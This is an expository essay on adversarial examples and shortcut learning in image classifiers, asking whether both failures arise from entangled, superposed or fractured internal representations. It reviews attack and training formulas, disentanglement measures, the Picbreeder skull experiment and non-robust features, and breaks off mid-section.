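# Adversarial examples and shortcut learning as evidence of entangled representations in neural networks

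## Adversarial examples, shortcuts and the claim that they share a cause

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, which training fits to examples. An image classifier is a network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "truck". Good classifiers correctly label nearly all new pictures that resemble the ones they trained on, but they also fail in ways that people do not. A change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can change the label, and a classifier that recognizes cows on grass can mislabel a cow on a beach. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example and the reliance on grass a shortcut. Some of them suspect that both failures have the same cause, which is that the network's internal representations mix things people would treat as separate. This explanation combines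 several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### Adversarial examples

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input and $\delta$ for a change to that input. The altered input $x+\delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x), \qquad \text{and } x+\delta \text{ has the same true class as } x.$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the bound the experimenter sets on it. Most experiments use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. Others use $\ell_2$, the straight-line length of $\delta$.

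The condition on the true class is hard to formalize because no formula gives the true class of a photograph. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) includes only the other two conditions in its formal definition and adds in words that a person would still label the altered input correctly. In practice, experimenters choose a small $\varepsilon$ and assume that the true class stays the same. This assumption fails when $\varepsilon$ is large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each of them by more than 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell the pictures apart.

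To find such a $\delta$, an attacker runs the machinery of training the other way round. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when the network does badly on input $x$ with correct label $y$. The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

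$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attack moves every pixel in that direction by the full allowance $\varepsilon$, and one such step is often enough to cause a misclassification. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

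Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times with a smaller step size $\alpha$. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ pulls the result back inside the allowed region around the original $x$ whenever a step overshoots it. The attack usually starts from a random point in that region. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 such points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

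Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest known attacks within the bound. Accuracy on unaltered inputs is called clean accuracy. A robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. One of the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, had 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty steps of PGD. Researchers now mostly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy when each pixel value may move by 8 steps out of 255. After nearly a decade of work, an attacker can still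 change the model's label for about one in five of the test pictures it classifies correctly.

These models owe their resistance to adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an attack perturbs anew at each step. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

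The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the inputs it produces. The resulting robustness depends a good deal on the quality of the attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM inputs and cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later found that training on FGSM alone, at larger $\varepsilon$, gave no resistance to PGD, because the networks had fitted the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step attack produces.

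Adversarial examples also transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one network often fools another that was not used to create it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which brought adversarial examples to wide attention, reported transfer between networks of different design and between networks trained on different portions of the data. Networks also tend to give the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a maxout network and a much simpler linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, their labels matched 84.6% of the time. Transfer is not complete. The robust CIFAR-10 network above kept 64.2% accuracy against seven-step PGD computed on an independently trained copy of itself, and 50.0% against the same attack computed directly on the network. An attack on one network should have almost no effect on another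 if the weak spots were accidents of each network's random starting weights, so something common to the networks must account for a large part of the transfer. It could be the data, the geometry of the input space or the way trained networks encode what they learn.

### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning, the other failure, can occur without an attacker. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as those of the real world. Its plainest example is recognizing cows. If most cows in the training pictures stand on grassland, a network can detect cows well by detecting grass, but this rule fails when a cow is photographed on a beach.

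The definition depends on two kinds of test. Experimenters usually split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part, so that both come from the same distribution. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Data that differ systematically from the training set are out-of-distribution (o.o.d.). A rule that fails on i.i.d. test data has only memorised the training set. A shortcut works on i.i.d. test data but fails on o.o.d. data, while the intended rule works on both.

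Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. An ordinary test, which uses new pictures with the same arrangement, cannot show which rule the network learned. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so the network had gone by position. Nothing in the training data marked that rule as wrong. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The "true class" in the definition of an adversarial example also depends on human judgment, so both failures are departures from what people would do.

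Adversarial examples and shortcuts differ in other respects, so grouping them together requires an argument. An adversarial perturbation is found by searching against a particular network, and it usually means nothing to a person. A shortcut cue like grass is visible and easy to name, and it misleads the network on ordinary photographs.

### Representations and features

Each layer of a network computes a vector of activations $h$, with one number per unit, which is the layer's representation of the network's input. In a plain layered network, the later layers, including the readout (the final step that picks a label), receive information about the input only through $h$.

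The simplest guess about how such a vector carries meaning is that each unit stands for something. A more flexible proposal, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction $v_j$ in the space of activations, which may run across many units at once. Stevinson and colleagues write it as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j} a_j(x)\, v_j ,$$

where $a_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the input $x$. Their example of a feature is the property of being in French. Two texts that differ mainly in this property should have activation vectors that differ mainly along one direction. An experimenter can then read the feature by measuring how far $h$ extends along $v_j$, and alter it by adding a multiple of $v_j$ to $h$. Interventions of the latter sort do change what networks output, which is the best reason to think that the directions play a part in the computation.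 If two directions stand at right angles, reading one feature picks up nothing of the other; if they overlap, it picks up some of both. Overlap of this kind is one of several things that researchers mean when they call a representation entangled.

In this literature, "feature" can also mean a pattern in the input itself, such as grass or a faint high-frequency texture. A picture can contain such a pattern even if the network has no direction that represents it.

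### Two findings from 2013

The idea that adversarial examples reveal something about representations is often traced to Szegedy and colleagues, who reported two findings together, one of which concerned the meaning of single units. Researchers at the time interpreted a unit by looking for what the images that activated it most strongly had in common. Szegedy and colleagues did the same for random directions, which are random weighted combinations of the units in a layer. The resulting groups of images looked just as coherent, so by this test single units were no more meaningful than random directions.

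Szegedy and colleagues also reported adversarial examples. They used an optimisation method, slower than the gradient attacks above, to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label, and they reliably found changes too small to see.

Szegedy and colleagues reported both findings without deriving either from the other. They did not argue that tiny changes can upset a network because its units mean nothing in particular and its code is therefore a jumble. To explain adversarial examples, they suggested that such inputs form "pockets", so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies close to nearly every test image. They also examined how much each layer can magnify a small change in its input. Neither idea involves mixed-up features.

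The finding about units would also give the argument little support. A layer could encode colour and shape along two perpendicular directions that don't line up with any unit, and then the units would be uninformative even though nothing was entangled. Gathering the top images and looking for a theme may also be a lenient test that nearly any direction would pass.

A year later, two of the same researchers came closer to a claim about representations. Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that is convincing on natural data but exposed as a fake elsewhere, and inferred that the networks had not learned the true concepts behind the labels. They added that if two pictures that look identical can land in different classes, distance in a network's representation must be a poor guide to perceived similarity. But they also found that adversarial examples fill broad,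 continuous regions, and so rejected the earlier idea that they lie in pockets. Their own explanation, that networks behave too much like linear functions of many inputs, does not require a hidden representation.

### The entanglement reading

The explicit link came later and from two sides. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that adversarial examples arise because networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another; they trace the hypothesis to work on toy models by Elhage and colleagues in 2022. From the side of shortcuts, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, propose that conventional training splits single concepts into disconnected pieces and tangles the pieces with unrelated ones, and they count shortcut learning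 among the signs of it. Put together, the two arguments give what may be called the entanglement reading. It has four premises:

1. The failures come from the network's representation.
2. That representation mixes variables that people would separate.
3. The mixing causes the failures.
4. Adversarial examples and shortcuts share this cause.

Linear classifiers that work directly on pixels have no hidden layers, but Szegedy and colleagues found that they have adversarial examples too. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Adversarial examples can therefore exist without any learned representation, so their existence alone is not evidence that a network's representations are entangled. Entanglement might still cause them in deep networks, where the mechanism could be different. To test whether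 the representation is responsible for a shortcut, one can freeze it and retrain only the readout on data in which the shortcut no longer works. If accuracy recovers, the intended feature was already available and the original readout had relied on the wrong one.

Testing whether a representation mixes variables requires a list of those variables, and nobody has a complete one for natural images. In toy networks, the experimenter chooses the variables. Gorton and Lewis passed 100 known features through 20 hidden units and could measure exactly how many the network represented. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they had to use an indirect measure, the error a second network made when reconstructing the activations as a sum of a few directions. A large error may indicate that features are crowded together, but it doesn't show how many there are.

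Showing that crowding causes the failures requires changing the crowding alone and checking whether the failures change. Gorton and Lewis could do this in their toy networks, and they could also run the reverse experiment, making the networks robust and watching the crowding fall. In ResNet18 they could run only the reverse experiment, because they had no method for setting the amount of crowding in a real network. Stevinson and colleagues can set it at the last stage of an image classifier. They inserted a narrow layer just before the readout of vision transformers, a common type of image network, and varied its width. For a task with 100 classes, the layer had between 20 and 100 dimensions, and a narrower layer forces the directions that represent the classes to overlap more. Successful attacks on these networks had the structure expected from this overlap. This method controls only how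 much the class directions overlap at that last stage, not how crowded the features are in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues also call crowding a sufficient condition for vulnerability "though not necessary", so an adversarial example found outside such experiments may have some other cause.

The claim of a common cause has the least direct support. Geirhos and colleagues write that adversarial examples can "at least partly" be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning, because the tiny changes alter patterns that really do predict the label. Without that qualification, *Be Persistent* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2024) treats adversarial vulnerability as one of many problems caused by shortcut learning. Both papers, however, attribute the failures to the choice of cue, and a learner can choose the wrong cue while keeping every variable separate. Geirhos and colleagues retell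 a story about laboratory rats that seemed to tell the walls of a maze apart by colour but were in fact smelling the paint. The rats used a shortcut, but this does not suggest that they confuse colour with smell. To support the entanglement reading, an experiment would have to reduce the mixing in a network, with the training data held fixed, and find that both failures became rarer. If the network then resisted attacks but still failed to recognise a cow on a beach, mixing would remain a plausible cause of adversarial examples, but the shortcut would need a separate explanation.

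## What it means for a representation to be entangled, fractured or factored

An experiment that reduces mixing in a network needs a way to measure it, but researchers use "entangled" for at least four kinds of mixing. The variables behind the data may share coordinates of the representation, which can be called *mixed factors*. Features may outnumber dimensions, so that their directions overlap, which is *superposition*. A network may build the same concept several times, in pieces that interfere with unrelated concepts, which is a *fractured entangled representation*. Finally, the readout may add a spurious feature to the core feature when it picks a label, which is a *mixed decision*. A network can have any one of these without the others, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the rest.

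### Mixed factors

Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2013), in *Representation Learning*, treated data as the joint product of several factors of variation, such as an object's shape, its position and the light falling on it. They made it a goal of the field to disentangle these factors. On the strictest reading of that goal, each coordinate of the representation $h$ responds to one factor and stays still when the others change. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, turned this reading into a score for data whose factors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ the experimenter knows:

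$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(h_{j(k)};v_k)-\max_{j\neq j(k)} I(h_j;v_k)\Big).$$

Here $H(v_k)$ is the uncertainty about factor $k$, and $I(h_j;v_k)$ is how much knowing coordinate $h_j$ reduces it. The index $j(k)$ picks the coordinate most informative about factor $k$, and the score subtracts the information that the second most informative coordinate gives. A score of 1 means that, for each factor, one coordinate gives complete information and the others give none. A score near 0 means that the most informative coordinate is hardly more informative than the second.

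Single coordinates are too strict for some variables. The angle of a turning object needs two numbers, its sine and cosine, if the code is not to jump when the object completes a circle. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, therefore replaced coordinates with subspaces, and factors with transformations. Their definition starts from a group $G$ of transformations of the world, such as moving an object sideways, moving it up or down and changing its hue. Suppose $G$ splits into a product $G_1\times\dots\times G_n$, so that transformations from different parts can be applied in any order with the same result. Write $f(w)$ for the representation of a state of the world $w$. The representation is disentangled, relative to that split, if it meets two conditions. Every transformation $g$ of the world has a counterpart that acts on representations,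 so that

$$f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w),$$

and the representation space splits into parts $Z_1\times\dots\times Z_n$ such that $G_i$ changes only $Z_i$. An experimenter can test this by moving the object sideways and checking which parts of $h$ change.

Under the definition, rotation in three dimensions is a single variable, even though people name three, one for each axis. If you turn a book a quarter-circle about a vertical axis and then about a horizontal one, it ends up facing a different way than if you make the turns in the opposite order. Rotations about the three axes therefore do not form a product, and no representation can give each axis its own subspace in the required sense, though it can give one to the rotations as a whole.

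### Why unlabelled data cannot single out the factors

Someone has to supply the split into factors, and one might hope that enough data would reveal it. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that it cannot do so alone. The simplest case shows why. Let two independent factors $z_1$ and $z_2$, say the size and the brightness of an object, follow standard bell curves, and let a function $g$ turn them into a picture $x=g(z_1,z_2)$. Now define

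$$z'_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad z'_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These new variables are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A function $g'$ that undoes the rotation and then applies $g$ turns them into exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies. But each new variable mixes size with brightness. Both descriptions predict the same pictures, so no number of pictures can be evidence for one over the other.

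The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a smooth distribution. One stretches the scale of each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotates the factors together, and then reverses the stretching. This gives infinitely many alternatives in which every new variable depends on every old one.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets, using the leading unsupervised methods of the time. They found that the random seed and training settings influenced the disentanglement scores more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to identify well-disentangled models without labels for the factors.

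Under this theorem, a network can still learn a factored code, but something other than unlabelled data must select it. That could be the architecture, the training procedure, or pairs of pictures that differ in a single known factor. An image classifier has labels, but they specify only the class and leave open how the network should divide everything else. Some mixing of the factors people care about is therefore expected in an ordinary classifier and does not show that training went wrong.

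### Superposition and interference

Mixed factors can occur in a layer with plenty of room. Superposition results from a shortage of it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, set out the standard model. It is the sum from the linear representation hypothesis, $h=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\,w_i$, where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its direction, but the layer has only $m<d$ dimensions. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so some of the $w_i$ must overlap. If every direction has length 1, reading feature $i$ along its own direction gives

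$$w_i\cdot h = f_i+\sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j).$$

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is interference from the other features, with each activation multiplied by that feature's overlap with $w_i$. If ten other features each have an overlap of 0.1 and all have the value 1, the interference is as large as a fully active feature. If only one of them is active, the interference is 0.1, and a threshold can remove it. Layers can therefore store many features in few dimensions if the features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active.

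Two features that never take negative values can even share one dimension if they have opposite directions, so that $h=f_1-f_2$. The best linear readout explains only half of the variance of each. A readout that assigns positive values of $h$ to the first feature and negative values to the second is exactly right whenever at most one feature is active, and the share of variance it leaves unexplained approaches zero as the features become rarer. But when both features equal 1, $h$ is zero and the readout misses both.

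Shi and colleagues use the term superposition only when the feature directions overlap and a single decoder of a stated kind can recover every feature to within a stated error. In theoretical models, a linear decoder that can handle every combination of $k$ active features needs a layer whose width grows almost as fast as $k^2$. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of active features that would account for $h$, needs a width proportional to $k$, up to a logarithmic factor. A layer can therefore be wide enough for sparse optimisation to recover the features but too narrow for a linear decoder to do so.

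When the feature directions are known, one can measure superposition by the number of features recovered per dimension, or by the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

$$C_i=\frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

This capacity is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others and ½ for each of two features that share one dimension.

Researchers proposed superposition partly to explain polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to several features. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, because units also respond to several features when the feature directions are perpendicular but do not line up with the units, as in the earlier example of colour and shape. In that case, the features do not interfere with each other.

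Nobody knows a trained network's feature directions in advance, so researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions. This method assumes sparsity. Locatello and colleagues showed that an assumption of this kind is necessary, but if it is wrong, the recovered directions may be wrong too. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a high score is weak evidence that the network itself uses the recovered directions.

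### The skull experiment

Kumar and colleagues use "fractured" and "entangled" for two faults in how a network builds its output. A representation is fractured if the information behind a single concept is split into disconnected pieces that duplicate one another. It is entangled if behaviours that ought to be independent influence each other, as when the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the foliage in the background. Kenneth Stanley, one of the four authors, gives examples from the body in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*. If separate sets of genes built the left and right arms, that would be fracture, and if lengthening an arm also made the nose grow, that would be entanglement. The opposite of both is a unified factored representation, in which each concept appears once and stays separate from the rest.

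Fracture and superposition are opposite faults in one respect, because a fractured network encodes a concept several times when once would be enough, while a superposed network has too few dimensions for its concepts. Kumar and colleagues still suggest that superposition and polysemantic neurons are probably consequences of fractured and entangled circuitry. They do not test this experimentally, and in the model above a shortage of dimensions alone produces superposition.

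Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw fifteen images and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutated and recombined the networks that had drawn them. Each network draws a single picture by taking the position of each pixel, given by $x$, $y$ and the distance from the centre, and returning that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every input on the grid. Every hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so its values can be displayed as a picture too.

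One lineage on the site led to a symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the irregular network that drew it as a plain layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then gave a copy of the layered architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps, on all 256 × 256 pixels at once, to reproduce the skull. The trained network's skull looks the same as the evolved one. They had to rewrite the network because gradient descent had failed on the original wiring in all three attempts. Rewriting it also made the comparison fairer, since the evolved solution was one of the weight settings the trained network could have reached.

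The neurons differ between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists through the later ones. Separate neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network has only 24 distinct neuron pictures. In the trained network, the neuron pictures show fine, irregular patterns, and the two sides do not match until the output layer.

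A second test varied one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and most changes left the skull recognisable and symmetrical. In the trained network, single weights distorted the skull in ways the experimenters found meaningless. Kumar and colleagues printed the weight sweeps that showed each network at its best, and released the full set. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, while in the trained network a weight that changed the size of the fruit also changed the stem. Training networks with a more standard activation function did not remove the disorder.

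### The change-of-basis objection

Kumar and colleagues ran two further tests of whether the trained network contains the same order in a rotated form, along directions that do not line up with its neurons. First, they applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and drew pictures of those directions instead of the neurons. The pictures looked slightly more orderly, but far less so than those of the evolved network. Since PCA gives only one of infinitely many rotations, they also picked a random column of the weight matrix in a random layer and moved it along a random direction, which is equivalent to varying one weight after a random rotation. The evolved network's image again changed in meaningful and symmetrical ways, while the trained network's image again became distorted.

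The second test is better evidence about symmetry than about separation. Whatever the rotation, a small step in a random direction produces a weighted sum of the changes that the individual weights would produce. Random directions break the skull's symmetry, and a sum of symmetrical changes would not, so no rotation gives the trained network weights that all preserve it. But random directions would look mixed even in a network with separate weights for the mouth and the eyes, because adding a change of one to a change of the other alters both. The reply therefore supports the claim of fracture, that the two sides of the skull do not come from one shared encoding, more strongly than the claim of entanglement.

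### Other criticisms

Critics have also asked what made the evolved network so orderly. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, call the evidence for unified factored representations limited because the Picbreeder images came from a process curated by people. They also found the evolved networks unusually sparse. When they kept such a network's connections, gave them new random weights and trained it with Adam, a common form of gradient descent, some hidden neurons became symmetrical, but the effect was fragile and depended on the training settings. They also trained a dense network, then repeatedly deleted one of any two neurons in a layer that had nearly identical pictures and retrained the rest. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical neuron pictures. Since the method deletes only near-duplicates,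 gradient descent may already have found partly organised features that the duplicates hid.

Do and colleagues measure what Kumar and colleagues had judged by eye. They perturb each nonzero weight in turn, use a vision-language model to check whether the image still shows a skull, and report the share of weights for which it does. Deleting duplicates gave scores above 0, while three standard pruning methods scored 0 at the same network size. However, a weight that hardly affects the image passes the test whether or not it controls anything meaningful. The score measures how well the skull withstands changes to the weights, and a network could score well without a separate control for the mouth.

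Evolution alone does not seem to produce the order. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT was given the Picbreeder images as fixed targets, with no human selection, and produced networks with far more neurons and connections than the originals. *Introduction*, an Alignment Forum post on modularity, likewise describes networks evolved by genetic algorithms as mostly tangled and undivided, but says modern trained networks have some modular structure. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything resembling a face. The human breeders are a plausible source of that order, because people tend to pick symmetrical blobs over shapeless ones.

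Lehman and Stanley have since weakened the case for open-ended search. In *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), they and their co-authors trained networks by gradient descent to draw the butterfly, while a second network penalised activations that it could not compress. The hidden neurons became visibly more regular, but a regular representation need not be factored. Kumar and colleagues had already pointed out that the shortest encoding of a skull need not contain a separate control for a wink or an opening jaw.

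A more basic objection is that entanglement may be useful in some way that people do not understand. Stanley said on The Jim Rutt Show that he finds this implausible because modular organisation has so many advantages in engineering and evolution. His analogy gives a reason to expect that an entangled network will be hard to build on, but it does not measure how much entanglement hinders any particular network.

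### What the skull can show about failures

Adversarial examples and shortcut learning are both failures in a network's outputs. The two skull networks have nearly the same outputs for every pixel on the grid, so they must also make nearly the same mistakes on those inputs. They differ visibly only when someone alters their weights. This fits the main concerns of Kumar and colleagues, which are difficulties with creativity, further learning and generalisation where training data are sparse. Shortcut learning could be a case of poor generalisation where data are sparse, but the skull experiment cannot test this because its training data covered the entire grid.

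Kumar and colleagues use behaviour as evidence from larger models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added up three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials. Asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it wrongly answered ten each time. Kumar and colleagues infer that the model used separate procedures for adding different things. A single procedure that received badly encoded numbers in the second case would produce the same pattern. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but they reply that the fracture may persist even when the answers are correct. If so, behaviour can suggest fracture but can never rule it out, and only examining the network's internals would settle the matter.

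Shortcut learning is part of the same evidence, but Kumar and colleagues mention it only in passing. They do not argue that a network that relies on grass has encoded "cow" in several pieces or entangled "cow" with "grass". Their paper does not mention adversarial examples, so the claim that these are evidence of entanglement must rest on superposition or some other mechanism.

### Mixed decisions

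A classifier that relies on grass to detect cows can do so with a perfectly tidy representation. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the picture contains the shape of a cow and −1 if it does not, let $b(x)$ be 1 for grass and −1 for any other background, and let the readout say "cow" whenever

$$s(x)=\alpha\,c(x)+\beta\,b(x)$$

is positive. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=2$, a cow on a beach scores −1 and the classifier misses it. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$ the same cow scores 1 and gets the right label, though a cow on grass would have scored 3. The decision is mixed in both cases, but only the first produces an error.

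To measure a mixed decision, an experimenter changes the background, keeps the animal the same, and records how much the score changes, which is $2\beta$ in this example. The measurement does not depend on where $c$ and $b$ lie in the representation. They could occupy separate units, perpendicular directions or overlapping directions, and the readout could still combine them with the same weights.

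### Whose variables count

Each of these measures requires a list of variables, which can come from people or from the process that generated the data. In the skull experiment, the list comes from people. A single fixed picture has no process behind it in which the jaw opens while the eyes stay still, so nothing in the pixels identifies mouth height as a separate variable. Symmetry, however, is visible in the picture, and a learner could exploit it. Experimenters use their knowledge of faces when they judge a wink meaningful and another distortion meaningless. The breeders on Picbreeder also had that knowledge and used it in every choice, but the trained network never had it.

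The causal standard is based on which variables can change independently in the world. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured entangled representations in causal terms: two representations can match on all the observed data and still give different predictions about an intervention. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every other animal stands elsewhere, a unit that detects cows and one that detects grass give the same output for every picture. Moving a cow to a beach is an intervention, after which only the cow unit would still respond.

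The variables people would list can differ from the causal ones. A camera sensor's noise pattern varies independently of the scene and affects every photograph, but hardly anyone would name it among a picture's contents. A photograph's brightness, which people would name, depends on the lamp, the exposure time and the object's surface, each of which can change by itself. A network that encoded the lamp and the exposure separately might look disordered to a person searching for a single brightness feature. The second premise of the entanglement reading refers to variables that people would separate. A causal version would be a different claim, though easier to test where interventions are possible.

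### Three test cases

The four senses come apart most clearly in cases built to satisfy one and violate another.

| Case | Mixed factors | Superposition | Fractured entangled representation | Mixed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factored code, rotated away from the neuron axes | Yes by coordinates, no by subspaces | No | No | Depends on the readout |
| Factored code whose readout uses the background | No | No | No | Yes |
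| Superposed code that makes no errors on ordinary data | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Rotating a factored code by 45 degrees, as with size and brightness above, reduces its mutual information gap to zero, because both coordinates become equally informative about each factor. But a linear readout can compensate for the rotation in its weights, so that the classifier computes the same function as before, with the same adversarial examples and the same shortcuts. Mixing that exists only relative to the neuron axes therefore cannot cause either failure, and a score that detects only this kind of mixing cannot be used to test whether entanglement does.

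A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows fails on a picture of a cow on a beach, even if its representation encodes cow and grass separately. Retraining the readout on pictures in which grass doesn't predict cows would fix this, but separating the features further would not. An experimenter who saw only the errors could not tell this network from one whose representation had merged cow and grass.

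The superposed code is harder to judge. Suppose two features share a dimension as described above and never occur together in ordinary pictures. The readout recovers both exactly, and tests on such pictures don't reveal the overlap. The layer is still entangled, because a picture that activated both features would erase both. Whether this matters depends on who supplies the pictures, since an attacker may be able to construct one that combines the two features.

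## Non-robust features: the argument that perturbations carry real signal

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that ordinary pictures contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, that networks learn them because they improve accuracy, and that an attack replaces the patterns of one class with those of another. This is a simpler explanation than interference, which would let an attacker mislead a network by activating features that the picture does not contain. If the paper is right, adversarial examples need not reveal any disorder in the representation.

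### Useful and robustly useful features

Suppose there are two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Ilyas and colleagues call any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers a feature, once they have shifted and scaled it to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho .$$

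It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second even for $\gamma=0$. This means that it predicts the correct label on ordinary images but the wrong one under attack.

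For linear features, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, split the second quantity into two parts. If $f(x)=a\cdot x/\sigma_a$, where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of $a\cdot x$ over the data, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\sigma_a},$$

where $\|a\|_*$ is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change $a\cdot x$. A feature is therefore fragile when an attacker can move it far compared with how much it varies from one natural picture to the next. An ordinary training loss takes no account of the subtracted term. It falls whenever the network uses a predictive feature, fragile or not.

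### Filtering a dataset through a network

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. They took an adversarially trained network and wrote $g(x)$ for the activations of its penultimate layer, which are all that its readout uses. For each training picture $x$ they picked another training picture at random and altered it by gradient descent until its activations nearly matched those of $x$, which amounts to solving

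$$\min_{x_r}\;\|g(x_r)-g(x)\|_2 .$$

They gave the result the label of $x$. The features that the robust network uses should then predict the label as well as before. Anything left over from the starting picture should not help predict it, because they chose that picture without regard to the label. Ilyas and colleagues called the resulting set of pictures a robust dataset. They made a non-robust dataset the same way from an ordinary network. Its pictures look much like their random starting points, so most of them seem mislabelled to a person.

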